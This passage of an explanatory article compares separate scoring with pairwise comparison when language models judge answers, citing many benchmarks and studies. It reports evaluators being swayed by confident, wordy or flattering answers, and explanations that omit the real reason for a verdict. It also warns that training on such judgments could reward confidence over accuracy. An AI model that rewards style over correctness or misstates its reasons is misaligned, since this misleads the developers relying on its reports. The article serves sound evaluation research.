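Tie-adjusted accuracy counts each tie as half right, because a developer who has to choose between tied answers can only toss a coin. If t is the share of ties and a is the agreement on the remaining pairs, it is approximately

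(1 − t) × a + t/2

If comparison had reduced ties to 3.9 percent but left agreement at 75.2 percent, tie-adjusted accuracy would have risen to about 74 percent. So about 14 of the 20 points gained came from breaking ties, and the rest came from agreeing more often with the ratings.

Recovery measures how much the evaluator's choices improve the answers that users receive:

Recovery = (average quality of chosen answers − average quality of random choices) / (average quality of best answers − average quality of random choices)

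Recovery is 0 percent for random choice and 100 percent for always choosing the best answer. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice has an expected quality of about 0.74. If the evaluator gives all four the same score, the developer does no better than random choice, even if the score fairly describes each answer.

Direct comparison showed that GPT-5 could distinguish many of the answers it had scored equally. Scoring answers separately, GPT-5 gave both the same score in 3,662 pairs where the ratings favoured one. When it compared the answers directly, it chose a winner in 97.9 percent of these pairs, and its accuracy on them was 78.5 percent. Accuracy rose from 66.3 percent where the difference in quality was small to 94.1 percent where it was large. GPT-5 had used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, so finer scoring might also have separated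 some of the answers.

The overall gain is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because Landesberg included 500 pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad, and comparison was almost perfect on those.

Ties are less of a problem when the answers differ more. In Landesberg's other tests, separate scores tied on 37 percent of pairs of maths answers and 19 percent of pairs from RewardBench 2, where only one answer to each question is correct. Recovery from separate scores on RewardBench 2 was about 87 percent, which leaves little for comparison to add. Recovery also depends on the evaluator. On a sample of 500 Chatbot Arena questions with four answers each, it was 69 percent for GPT-5.2's separate scores and 24 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

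Developers often validate an evaluator by checking how closely its scores correlate with human ratings across a large set of answers, which can hide the ties. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Some questions get weak answers from every model, and an evaluator can recognise those questions without being able to tell which of four answers is best. Adding deliberately bad answers raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing between similar answers.

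### A test on replies that use personal history

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri et al., 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested whether evaluators can tell when an assistant misuses something the user said earlier. In one conversation, a user looking for a college course said it had to be fully online because their working hours were unpredictable. Their hours later became regular, and they said a hybrid course would be fine. The good reply used the new preference, while the flawed one still recommended only online courses.

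The benchmark has 403 such pairs. Five evaluators, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, scored each reply from 1 to 5 and also compared the replies in both orders. The good reply scored higher in 63.0 percent of pairs and tied in 35.9 percent. In comparisons, the evaluators chose the good reply 89.0 percent of the time and gave the same verdict in both orders on 90.5 percent of pairs. Since a pair whose verdict changes has one right verdict and one wrong one, the evaluators were right in both orders on about 84 percent of pairs and wrong in both on about 6 percent.

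| Outcome | Separate scores | Comparison in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Good reply preferred | 63% | 84% |
| Tie, or verdict changed with the order | 36% | 10% |
| Flawed reply preferred | 1% | 6% |

When the scores differed, the right reply almost always had the higher one. Comparison settled many of the ties, but it also consistently chose the flawed reply in more cases than separate scoring did. If ties count as half right, separate scoring is about 81 percent accurate and comparison about 89 percent, an 8-point advantage for a developer who has to choose one reply. A developer who sends ties to a person for review might prefer separate scoring, because it rarely ranks a flawed reply first.

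Liu and colleagues give the comparison result little weight. They argue that seeing the good reply makes the flaw obvious, which it would not be in practice, when an evaluator has only one reply to judge. This objection is good if the evaluator monitors a chatbot's replies, but weaker if it chooses between several candidates. Comparison also does not identify the kind of error. When the evaluators judged replies individually, they often detected a problem but misclassified it. In 27 percent of cases where a reply had ignored relevant information, they classified the error as using information that did not apply.

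The benchmark concerns the use of personal information rather than factual accuracy, but some of its errors resemble a missing safety warning. In one case, a user had mentioned their daughter's severe peanut allergy, and the flawed reply recommended a gym's nutrition station without mentioning the allergy. Nothing in the reply indicates that something is missing. Four of the evaluators, judging replies individually, recognised between 16 and 66 percent of complete omissions like this one. A second reply that mentions the allergy could make the omission easier to notice, just as Answer A's warning about cold remedies could draw attention to its absence from another answer.

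### Choosing among four answers

The advantage of comparison is less certain with more than two answers. Landesberg's main test had 5,000 questions with four answers each. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately, two or more answers tied for the highest score on 99 percent of questions. Choosing at random among the tied answers picked the best one on 31.6 percent of questions, compared with 25 percent by chance. On 3,741 of the questions, ranking the answers with the available pairwise verdicts raised the share of correct picks to 40.8 percent and raised recovery from about 21 to 51 percent. But almost none of those questions had verdicts for all six pairs of answers, so Landesberg treats the result as exploratory.

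A stricter test, in which the evaluators compared every pair among the four answers, gave the opposite result. Landesberg also calculated what the result would have been with only four of the six comparisons, to bring the amount of text closer to the amount used for scoring.

| Evaluator | Questions | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six pairs | Recovery, four of the six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
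| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

With both evaluators, comparing all the pairs led to worse choices than scoring did and used more than twice as much text.

The results may differ because of how well scoring did in each test. Recovery from GPT-5's separate scores was about 21 percent on the 7,000 pairs but almost 80 percent in the test with 40 questions. In the first test, even fairly inaccurate comparisons would improve on so many random choices. In the second, the scores already led to good choices, so comparison had less to correct and more opportunity to introduce mistakes. Landesberg concludes that comparison helps only when its verdicts are accurate enough for the task. That may also explain the result for GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model whose scores left plenty of room for improvement.

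Mistakes can also add up when a ranking depends on several verdicts. If each comparison is right 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the best of four answers wins all three of its comparisons only about half the time. It can still finish first with two wins, but another answer may match or beat it. The test used one call for each of the six pairs, presenting each pair in only one order, so it could not cancel out any order effects.

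The samples are small, especially for GPT-5, where different choices on a few questions could noticeably change the result. Four comparisons did better than six with both evaluators, which is odd because the extra verdicts should normally help, but this may be due to chance. The test is a good reason not to assume that comparison will improve a choice among four answers, but it is too small to show that scoring is generally better.

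### When the answers differ in many ways

Planted-error tests can make comparison look easier than it is. If two answers are identical except for one number, such as a dose, the evaluator only has to find that difference and judge it. Real answers usually also differ in wording, structure and choice of facts, which makes a wrong dose easier to overlook.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed the *RankJudge* benchmark to avoid this shortcut. They had GPT-5.5 write two conversations about the same source document and put one flaw into a single turn of one of them. The flaw might be a contradiction of an earlier statement, an evasive answer or an invented one. To get credit, an evaluator had to choose the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. Tang and colleagues tested 21 models on 652 pairs about machine learning, biomedicine and finance.

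Requiring the evaluator to find the flaw guards against lucky guesses. An evaluator that prefers Answer A because of its plain style would get the right result without noticing the dose in Answer B. Weaker models in the benchmark often named the wrong type of flaw, calling many different faults "evasion".

On a sample of 100 pairs, the same models also scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations over 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones, so it could recognise many of these flaws without a comparison. For the three weakest models, the average difference was less than 1 point. The 21 models ranked in a broadly similar order under both formats, with a correlation of 0.81. Tang and colleagues compared rankings and score differences, not the share of flaws that each format caught, so their results are not evidence that comparison finds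 more errors.

Most of the benchmark's categories concern how well the assistant handles a conversation, including whether it asks for clarification and remembers the user's instructions. Invented answers to questions the source could not answer were among the easiest flaws to catch, probably because the evaluator could check them against the source. But the benchmark has no separate category for ordinary factual errors, such as an incorrect dose.

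### Differences between evaluators and tasks

Some models do far worse at comparison than at scoring. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) measures correctness directly by testing whether models can tell correct mathematical proofs from flawed ones. Gödel-Prover-SFT, a model trained to write proofs, was right 36.4 percent of the time with separate scores but only 0.8 percent with comparison. RISE-Judge, a model trained for evaluation, improved from 18.9 percent with separate scores to 32.0 percent with comparison.

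The comparison test required a model to choose the correct proof in both orders. A model that always chose the first proof would therefore score zero, which is close to what happened with Gödel-Prover-SFT. Random guessing would succeed about 25 percent of the time, so even RISE-Judge's 32 percent was only a little better than chance. RISE-Judge was right on 96 percent of pairs when it could detect the flaw by recognising the text's language, but on none when an elaborate structure disguised faulty reasoning. Seeing the correct proof alongside the flawed one did not help a model that could not follow the mathematics.

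Comparison has a clearer advantage in judging images and video. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models' verdicts matched people's preferences. Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model that accepts images, matched people on 58 percent of one set of image edits when it scored them separately and 84 percent when it compared them. The gain was much smaller on one set of videos, from 57 to 62 percent. One model already trained to evaluate images did slightly worse on the same edits with comparison, falling from 75.0 to 73.3 percent.

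Comparisons were also more stable when Li and colleagues ran the Qwen model five times on the same material. On one set of image edits, agreement between runs rose from 0.58 with single scores to 0.71 with comparisons, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. These results concern visual quality and how well the images followed instructions. They are a reason to try comparison when the difference is visible in the outputs, but they are little evidence that it helps detect false statements, which often look like true ones.

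### Factual errors and recent models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more direct tests of whether an evaluator can find factual errors. Its factuality section has 475 questions from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some errors occurred naturally, and others came from models instructed to make subtle factual mistakes. Two language models labelled the answers independently, the researchers kept only the answers on which both models agreed, and people checked a sample of the labels. Errors that neither model could recognise may therefore be missing from the benchmark or wrongly marked as accurate.

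In mid-2025, Claude Opus 4 chose the accurate answer on 82.7 percent of these questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 75.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 67.4 percent. Malik and colleagues had each model rate the answers separately and also choose among all four, then reported results from whichever method did better overall. The scores measure how well the models find factual errors, but they do not isolate the effect of comparison.

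In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had newer models score each answer separately. Both work at Composo AI, which sells evaluation tools. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 chose the right answer on 71.7 percent of questions across five sections of RewardBench 2. Its scores tied on 20.4 percent of questions. Lail and Markham counted every tie as wrong, so ties caused most of its failures, as they did in PersEvalBench.

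Adding a sentence to the prompt telling the evaluator to focus on factual accuracy and look for false or unsupported statements made no significant difference on the factuality questions. A similar sentence about mathematical reasoning, however, raised accuracy on the maths questions by 12 points. Evidence or a contrasting answer may help an evaluator more than a reminder to look for mistakes.

GPT-5.4 scored above 71.7 percent in the PCFJudge tests, where it saw four answers at once, but the gap does not measure the benefit of comparison. The PCFJudge tests covered only factuality, while the 71.7 percent figure also covers maths, safety and following precise instructions. GPT-5.4 did particularly badly on instructions, at 34 percent.

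JudgeBench often tests expert knowledge, but its results for recent models come only from comparisons, so they don't show how many of the same errors a model would have caught by scoring each answer separately. To test this on the paracetamol question, a developer would need to give the same evaluator Answers A and B both as a pair and separately, with the same leaflet, and check whether it identifies the 6-gram limit as the mistake each time.

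## When comparison favours the wrong answer

An evaluator that compares two answers responds to irrelevant differences as well as factual ones. It may choose an answer that gives the wrong daily maximum for paracetamol because of its confident tone. This can happen if the evaluator can't identify the correct maximum, or if it detects a possible mistake but treats it as minor.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an evaluator internally rates each answer on a 10-point scale. When it scores an answer, it rounds the rating to a whole number, and when it compares two answers, it picks the one with the higher unrounded rating. Answer A gets 9.2. Answer B would also get 9.2, but it loses 0.3 points for the wrong limit and gains 0.5 for a confident tone, which brings it to 9.4. The evaluator therefore scores both answers 9 but picks B when it compares them.

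| Version of Answer B | Impression of A | Impression of B | Separate scores | Winner of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit, plain tone | 9.2 | 8.9 | 9 and 9 | A |
| Wrong limit, confident tone | 9.2 | 9.4 | 9 and 9 | B |
| The same, but the error costs 3 points | 9.2 | 6.7 | 9 and 7 | A |

In the first two rows, rounding hides both the error and the tone, so the scores tie. Comparison reflects the small penalty for the error, but also the larger benefit of the tone. Both methods favour A once the evaluator treats the error as serious, which is more likely if it has the leaflet.

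### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how often this kind of distraction changes a verdict. They say that an evaluator is distracted if

R(y) ≠ R(y_f), although p(y) = p(y_f)

Here y is an answer, y_f is the same answer with an irrelevant feature added, p is how well an answer meets the stated criterion, and R is the evaluator's verdict. They tested three distractor features:

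- assertiveness, meaning confident and authoritative phrasing
- prolixity, meaning more words and more complex vocabulary
- sycophancy, meaning an overly agreeable or flattering tone

The evaluators were four open-weight models, two small and two large. Each scored answers individually on a scale of 1 to 7 and also compared them in both orders, with ties allowed.

One of the two datasets has 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions. One, for example, asks how to pay taxes and requires exactly three paragraphs, certain keywords and some bullet points. A program can check whether an answer follows such instructions, so the correct verdict isn't a matter of opinion. The evaluators were told to judge only the formatting and to ignore length.

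The other dataset was MT-Bench, whose questions are open-ended. Tripathi and colleagues first recorded which of two answers each evaluator preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to add one of the three features without changing its facts, and ran the evaluation again. They counted a flip if the rewritten answer won.

The table gives the flip rates on MT-Bench, averaged over the three features. The tie rates come from pairs of answers to the formatting prompts where both answers followed every instruction, so a tie was correct.

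| Evaluator | Flips, scores | Flips, comparison | Ties, scores | Ties, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, preferences flipped in about 35 percent of cases when the models compared answers and 9 percent when they scored them. The three features had almost identical effects, and the large models were no more resistant than the small ones.

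A flip on MT-Bench isn't always a mistake. Some of the original answers came from weak early models such as LLaMA-13B, and o3-mini may have made them clearer as well as more confident. A neutral rewrite by the same model would have separated the two effects, but the experiment didn't include one.

In a stricter test, Tripathi and colleagues used the formatting prompts to write answers that broke one, two or all three instructions, and paired each with an answer that broke none. The two large evaluators could usually identify the better answer by either comparison or scoring, especially when the other answer broke several instructions. When the worse answer was also more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, particularly if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while scoring stayed about as accurate. Answer B resembles the assertive answers that broke one instruction.

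The effect can also distort public rankings of models. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six models in MT-Bench, made the answers of the three lowest more assertive, and ranked them again. The three climbed sharply when the evaluator compared answers, although their content had not improved, and the ranking changed less when the evaluator scored them. A developer who trains a model on such comparisons could therefore end up rewarding confidence instead of accuracy.

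### Whether scores resist distractors or just miss differences

An evaluator that gave every answer 7 out of 7 would be useless, but it would beat all four evaluators in the table on both measures, because it would never flip and would call every pair of equal answers a tie. A low flip rate could therefore mean that an evaluator ignores irrelevant features, or only that its scores are too coarse to show those features' effect.

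Coarse scores probably account for part of the result. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the seven possible scores, weighting each by the probability the evaluator gave it. Two such averages would rarely be exactly equal, so the researchers presumably rounded them before counting ties. Rounding would hide small effects of tone as well as small differences in quality.

The test with broken instructions is better evidence that scoring is sound, because an evaluator that couldn't tell good answers from bad would have failed it. But a missing keyword is much easier to detect than a wrong dose. In the planted-error tests by Doddapaneni and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo missed more than half of the factual errors when it scored answers separately. Such an evaluator might give Answer B the same score whatever its tone, because it failed to detect the wrong 6-gram limit.

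Experiments on recorded speech show that scoring clips separately can hide a bias that appears when an evaluator compares them. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six models that evaluate speech quality. In one experiment, they made clips 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else. SQ-LLM gave the louder clips the same whole-number scores as the originals, but when it compared the two versions, it preferred the louder one 59 percent of the time, counting ties as half. All five evaluators that could make comparisons preferred the louder clips, at rates between 54 and 62 percent.

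The gap was much wider for an evaluator called UniSRM when the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip. UniSRM chose the padded clip in only 7 percent of comparisons, so the silence clearly affected its judgments, yet it gave 86 percent of the padded clips the same score as the originals.

An evaluator's hidden bias towards a certain tone does little harm when two answers get the same score, because the developer still has to choose between them at random or ask a person. The bias could start to matter if the developer adopts a finer scale, which may separate answers by tone as well as by quality.

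Telling the evaluator to ignore a distractor may not help much. Huo and colleagues had evaluators compare simplified sentences with longer originals that meant the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the longer version 70.1 percent of the time, and 69.5 percent of the time after they added an instruction not to let position or length influence the verdict. Human listeners chose the longer version only 55 percent of the time, too close to an even split to count as a preference.

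The evaluators' explanations rarely revealed the cause either. When only the volume had changed, UniSRM's explanations never included words such as "loud" or "volume" and instead referred to naturalness and quality. Similarly, an explanation for choosing Answer B might mention its clarity but not its confident tone.

### Analysing each answer before comparing them

Comparison may do worse than scoring only when the wrong answer has an attractive style. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench, with 1,131 human judgments, and on 319 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar benchmark. In each adversarial pair, one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks good but doesn't. The researchers also tested their own method, PRePAIR, in which the evaluator analyses each answer alone before comparing the two.

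The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human choice.

| Evaluator | Adversarial, scores | Adversarial, comparison | Adversarial, PRePAIR | Ordinary, scores | Ordinary, comparison | Ordinary, PRePAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
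| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

All four models did better on the adversarial pairs when they scored the answers than when they compared them, while the reverse was true on the ordinary pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's comparisons on the adversarial pairs were less accurate than random guessing, so the attractive style must have biased it towards the wrong answers.

Scoring's advantage on the adversarial pairs can't come from giving both answers the same score, because Jeong and colleagues used averages weighted by probability, which rarely tie. The MT-Bench test used whole-number scores, so ties may explain part of scoring's poor results on ordinary pairs. But comparison also won on 358 other ordinary pairs when the scores were finer, by 93.9 to 90.2 percent with GPT-4o.

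The evaluators often described an answer's weakness correctly and then chose that answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues found this in 64 of the 100 explanations they read for wrong comparisons. In other cases, comparing the answers seems to have made the evaluator give less weight to the question. When a user asked for an example of artificial intelligence, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer that listed many uses over one that described a single robot vacuum cleaner, because the list was broader.

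PRePAIR tries to prevent this by separating the analysis from the choice:

1. The evaluator reads the question and one answer, and explains how good the answer is.
2. It does the same for the other answer in a separate prompt.
3. It receives both answers and both explanations, and picks the better answer.

In the artificial intelligence case, PRePAIR led GPT-3.5 Turbo to identify that the user had asked for only one example and to choose the right answer.

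Writing the explanations in separate prompts appears to be important. When GPT-4o mini wrote both explanations in a single prompt, using the same format, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 68.7 percent, hardly better than with ordinary comparison. With separate prompts it was 78.1 percent. Asking for an explanation before an ordinary comparison made all four GPT models less accurate on these pairs. Jayarao and colleagues found gains instead, but they tested models trained to reason before answering.

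Jeong and colleagues report that PRePAIR improved accuracy on the adversarial pairs by an average of 24.48 percent across six models. This is a relative gain, and the average gain in percentage points is about 11. The largest gain, for Llama 3.1 8B, is uncertain because the paper gives that model's accuracy with ordinary comparison as 48.6 percent in one place and 61.4 percent in another. PRePAIR's improvement could therefore be 22 points or 9.

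Better evaluators gained less from PRePAIR. GPT-4o improved by only 0.3 points on the adversarial pairs, and both GPT-4o and GPT-4 would have done better scoring each answer separately. On ordinary pairs, PRePAIR lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 by about 3 points each. It seems most useful when a weaker evaluator compares answers written to seem impressive.

PRePAIR also needs an extra call to analyse each answer, but the evaluator can reuse that analysis in every comparison. Comparing ten answers in every pair and both orders takes 100 calls with PRePAIR instead of 90.

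Neither dataset measures how well evaluators find false statements. An evaluator that hasn't learned the daily maximum for paracetamol could analyse Answer B alone and find nothing wrong. Supplying the leaflet during the separate analyses could help the evaluator identify the conflict with the 4-gram limit before seeing the other answer. Even then, the final choice might not reflect its analysis.

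Developers can also try to train the weakness out of an evaluator. *FairJudge* (2026) describes training an evaluator on pairs with irrelevant features altered and rewarding it when its scores and comparisons agree. That reward isn't enough by itself, because an evaluator that favoured confident answers in both formats would also earn it.

### Winners that change from run to run

Comparison can also produce a winner when two answers are about equally good. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used 29 questions with two good answers each, one by GPT-4o mini and the other by GPT-4o. Two evaluators, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times. The flip rate in this study is the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict:

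Flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict) / (all runs)

If an answer wins 43 of 50 runs, for example, the flip rate is 14 percent. The mean flip rate across all questions and both evaluators was 13.6 percent. Most questions had much lower rates, but each evaluator had eight questions above 20 percent. One question reached 56 percent, so even its most common verdict came up in fewer than half the runs.

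When scored separately, the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The average gap between two answers to the same question was 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan found no significant difference between the two sets and concluded that having to choose makes evaluators exaggerate very small differences.

The scores don't fully support that conclusion. The significance test asked whether one model's answers scored higher across all the questions, so it could miss differences if each model was better on some of them. Individual scores varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores should vary by only about

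√(0.6²/50 + 0.6²/50) ≈ 0.12 points

GPT-4.1 mini's average gap was three times that, which suggests that its scores did separate some of the answers. No people judged the answers, so the study can't show which winners were wrong. In Landesberg's larger study, comparison usually picked the higher-rated answer when GPT-5's scores tied. In the formatting test by Tripathi and colleagues, the answers were equally good by design, so any winner was a mistake. When scores tie, it is therefore impossible to tell from the verdict alone whether the winner is better or was favoured because of a distractor.

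Repeating a comparison and taking the majority makes the result more stable. In Yagubyan's study, a single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6 percent of the time on average, and a majority of 11 runs matched it 95 percent of the time. Three runs would have been enough to reach 95 percent if the runs were independent and every question had the same flip rate of 13.6 percent. It took 11 because the flips were concentrated in about half of the questions. On those questions, it took 15 runs to match the 50-run majority 90 percent of the time, and even 50 runs weren't enough to reach 95 percent.

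The figure of 11 is a poor guide to other evaluators. The sample is small, both evaluators are older OpenAI models, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. The order of the answers also varied randomly between runs, which probably caused some of the flips. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the models' output as predictable as possible, cut the mean flip rate to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models had flip rates below 5 percent on factual questions, but there were only three such questions.

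Repetition can't correct a consistent preference for Answer B's tone, any more than it can correct an order effect.

Scores given to answers separately were unstable too. Yagubyan estimates that a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so a developer who sees one answer get 9 and another get 8 in a single run has little reason to believe the first is better.

### A false answer beside a worse one

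A false statement can look more believable next to one that is more obviously false. Psychologists call this a decoy effect, in which adding a poor option changes how people judge the others. *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) tested for it in nine language models, using articles about COVID-19 treatments. Each model read three articles together and rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5. The first was correct, the second was misinformation, and the third was either an unrelated article from the search results or a decoy that was more obviously false than the second.

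Each topic had four searches. The model could see its ratings from earlier searches in one version of the test and judged each search separately in the other. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of the misinformation that appeared in both conditions.

| Topic | Earlier ratings visible, no decoy | Earlier ratings visible, decoy | Separate searches, no decoy | Separate searches, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
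| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.02 | 3.51 | 3.06 | 3.14 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 2.88 | 3.27 | 3.29 | 3.44 |
| Monoclonal antibodies | 3.29 | 3.62 | 3.26 | 3.54 |

When GPT-4o had its earlier ratings in context, the decoy significantly raised its credibility ratings for the misinformation on all three topics. When it rated each search separately, the increase was significant only for monoclonal antibodies. This is a good reason to give an evaluator a fresh prompt for each question.

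The effect varied across models. With separate searches, the decoy lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of the misinformation on all three topics. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could see its earlier ratings, its ratings of the misinformation rose on two topics and fell on the third. The paper's figures for some other models are doubtful, because Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku have identical average ratings on every misinformation article. Liu and He conclude that larger and newer models are more vulnerable, but the mixed results and duplicated figures make that hard to accept.

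These were ratings of articles shown together, so they don't measure how often a decoy changes the winner of a comparison. The correct articles still received the highest average ratings when a decoy was present. The risk is greater when there is no correct answer to choose, or when a developer accepts anything above a certain score. For example, Answer B's limit of 6 grams of paracetamol a day could look moderate beside an answer that allows 20 grams, and pass.

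When an evaluator ranks several answers at once, the order of any two can also depend on what else is in the list. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one answer and checked whether the other two swapped places. Those answers swapped places in 7 to 11 percent of cases when the replaced answer came last in the prompt, and in 14 to 17 percent when it came first.

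### A preference for model-written work

An evaluator may also favour its own text or text from a model in the same family, a bias called self-preference. This is a particular problem where people still do better work than models. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

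On such tasks, an evaluator that preferred its own work could choose it over a person's better work. Similarly, it could choose its own fluent answer about paracetamol over a pharmacist's more accurate one.

A more capable evaluator may not be less biased towards its own answers. Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). But Huo and colleagues found that speech evaluators had no stable preference for output from their own model family.

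Self-preference can be hard to tell apart from other biases. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o mini favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of 29 questions, and it had written every answer labelled A. Yagubyan treats the result mainly as a preference for the answer shown first, but acknowledges that self-preference may explain part of it.

One precaution is to compare only answers written by the same model. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 both to write every answer and to judge different ways of finding and supplying documents, so any preference for its own writing would apply to both sides. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a different company, recheck the answers to 50 questions, and the two evaluators agreed moderately well.

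Adding a second evaluator from another company works for a developer choosing between two versions of one system, but not for someone comparing a chatbot's answer with a person's. The second evaluator may not recognise the chatbot's style as its own, but it could still prefer model-written text to human writing. If both evaluators share that preference, their agreement doesn't show which answer gives the right dose.

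## Making single scores finer and combining them with comparison

Scoring answers separately avoids some of the distractions that affect comparison, but it produces so many ties that it often can't show which answer is better. Developers usually see only the score the evaluator writes. Before writing it, the evaluator assigns a probability to every possible score, and those probabilities can separate two answers that get the same score.

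### Using the probabilities behind a score

Suppose an evaluator scores the two paracetamol answers out of 10, with these probabilities:

| Answer | Score of 8 | Score of 9 | Score of 10 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 15% | 50% | 35% | 9 | 9.2 |
| B, wrong daily maximum | 35% | 50% | 15% | 9 | 8.8 |

The written scores tie at 9. The mean multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results, so for Answer A it is

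8 × 0.15 + 9 × 0.50 + 10 × 0.35 = 9.2

Answer B's mean is 8.8, so the tie disappears and the developer picks A. A scale of 1 to 9 is safer because some models write 10 as two symbols, so the probability of a "1" covers both 1 and 10.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and test set. The 120 included some that used comparison. The table shows how often scoring each answer separately on a 9-point scale identified the answer that people preferred, counting ties as half right.

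| Evaluator | RewardBench, most likely score | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, most likely score | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |

Breaking ties accounts for about 3.7 of the 4 points GPT-4o gains on RewardBench when mean scores replace its most likely scores. The most likely scores tied on 17 percent of pairs, and the right answer had the higher mean in 72 percent of those.

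Asking for a score out of 99 didn't have the same effect. GPT-4o's most likely scores then tied on 20 percent of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7 percent.

Asking the evaluator to explain before scoring often removed the benefit, because the model then puts nearly all the probability on one score. Across the four models, dropping the explanation raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points with the mean score, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score. These older models had not been trained to reason, and the study used only one explanation prompt for each format. An evaluator that has to check a dose against a leaflet may need to reason first, even if this makes its probabilities less useful.

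GPT-4o, the strongest model, still did better when it compared the answers, reaching 90.5 percent on RewardBench against 88.0 percent with mean scores. The three small models did better on RewardBench with mean scores than with any form of comparison. Mean scores can also show a preference for Answer B's confident tone that rounding had hidden.

### When the probabilities are not available

A developer without access to the probabilities can estimate the mean by scoring each answer several times, at a temperature above zero so that the scores can vary, and averaging them. In the invented example, a single score for each answer would put A ahead 47 percent of the time, tie the two 36 percent of the time and put B ahead 17 percent of the time. Averaging five scores for each answer would put A ahead 76 percent of the time, tie the two 12 percent of the time and put B ahead 12 percent of the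 time.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested score averaging on 500 prompts with four answers each. Averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 percent, but accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent. Another version scored every answer once and rescored the top two only if they were close. In a simulation, it reached 51.0 percent accuracy with about 8 calls per prompt instead of 20.

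The evaluator can also give a range for each score. Landesberg found that ranges meant to contain the reference rating 95 percent of the time contained it only 74 percent of the time. The ranges still helped decide which prompts to send to a better evaluator. Sending the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges captured 26 percent of the possible improvement, while choosing prompts by the gap between the top two scores captured 5 percent.

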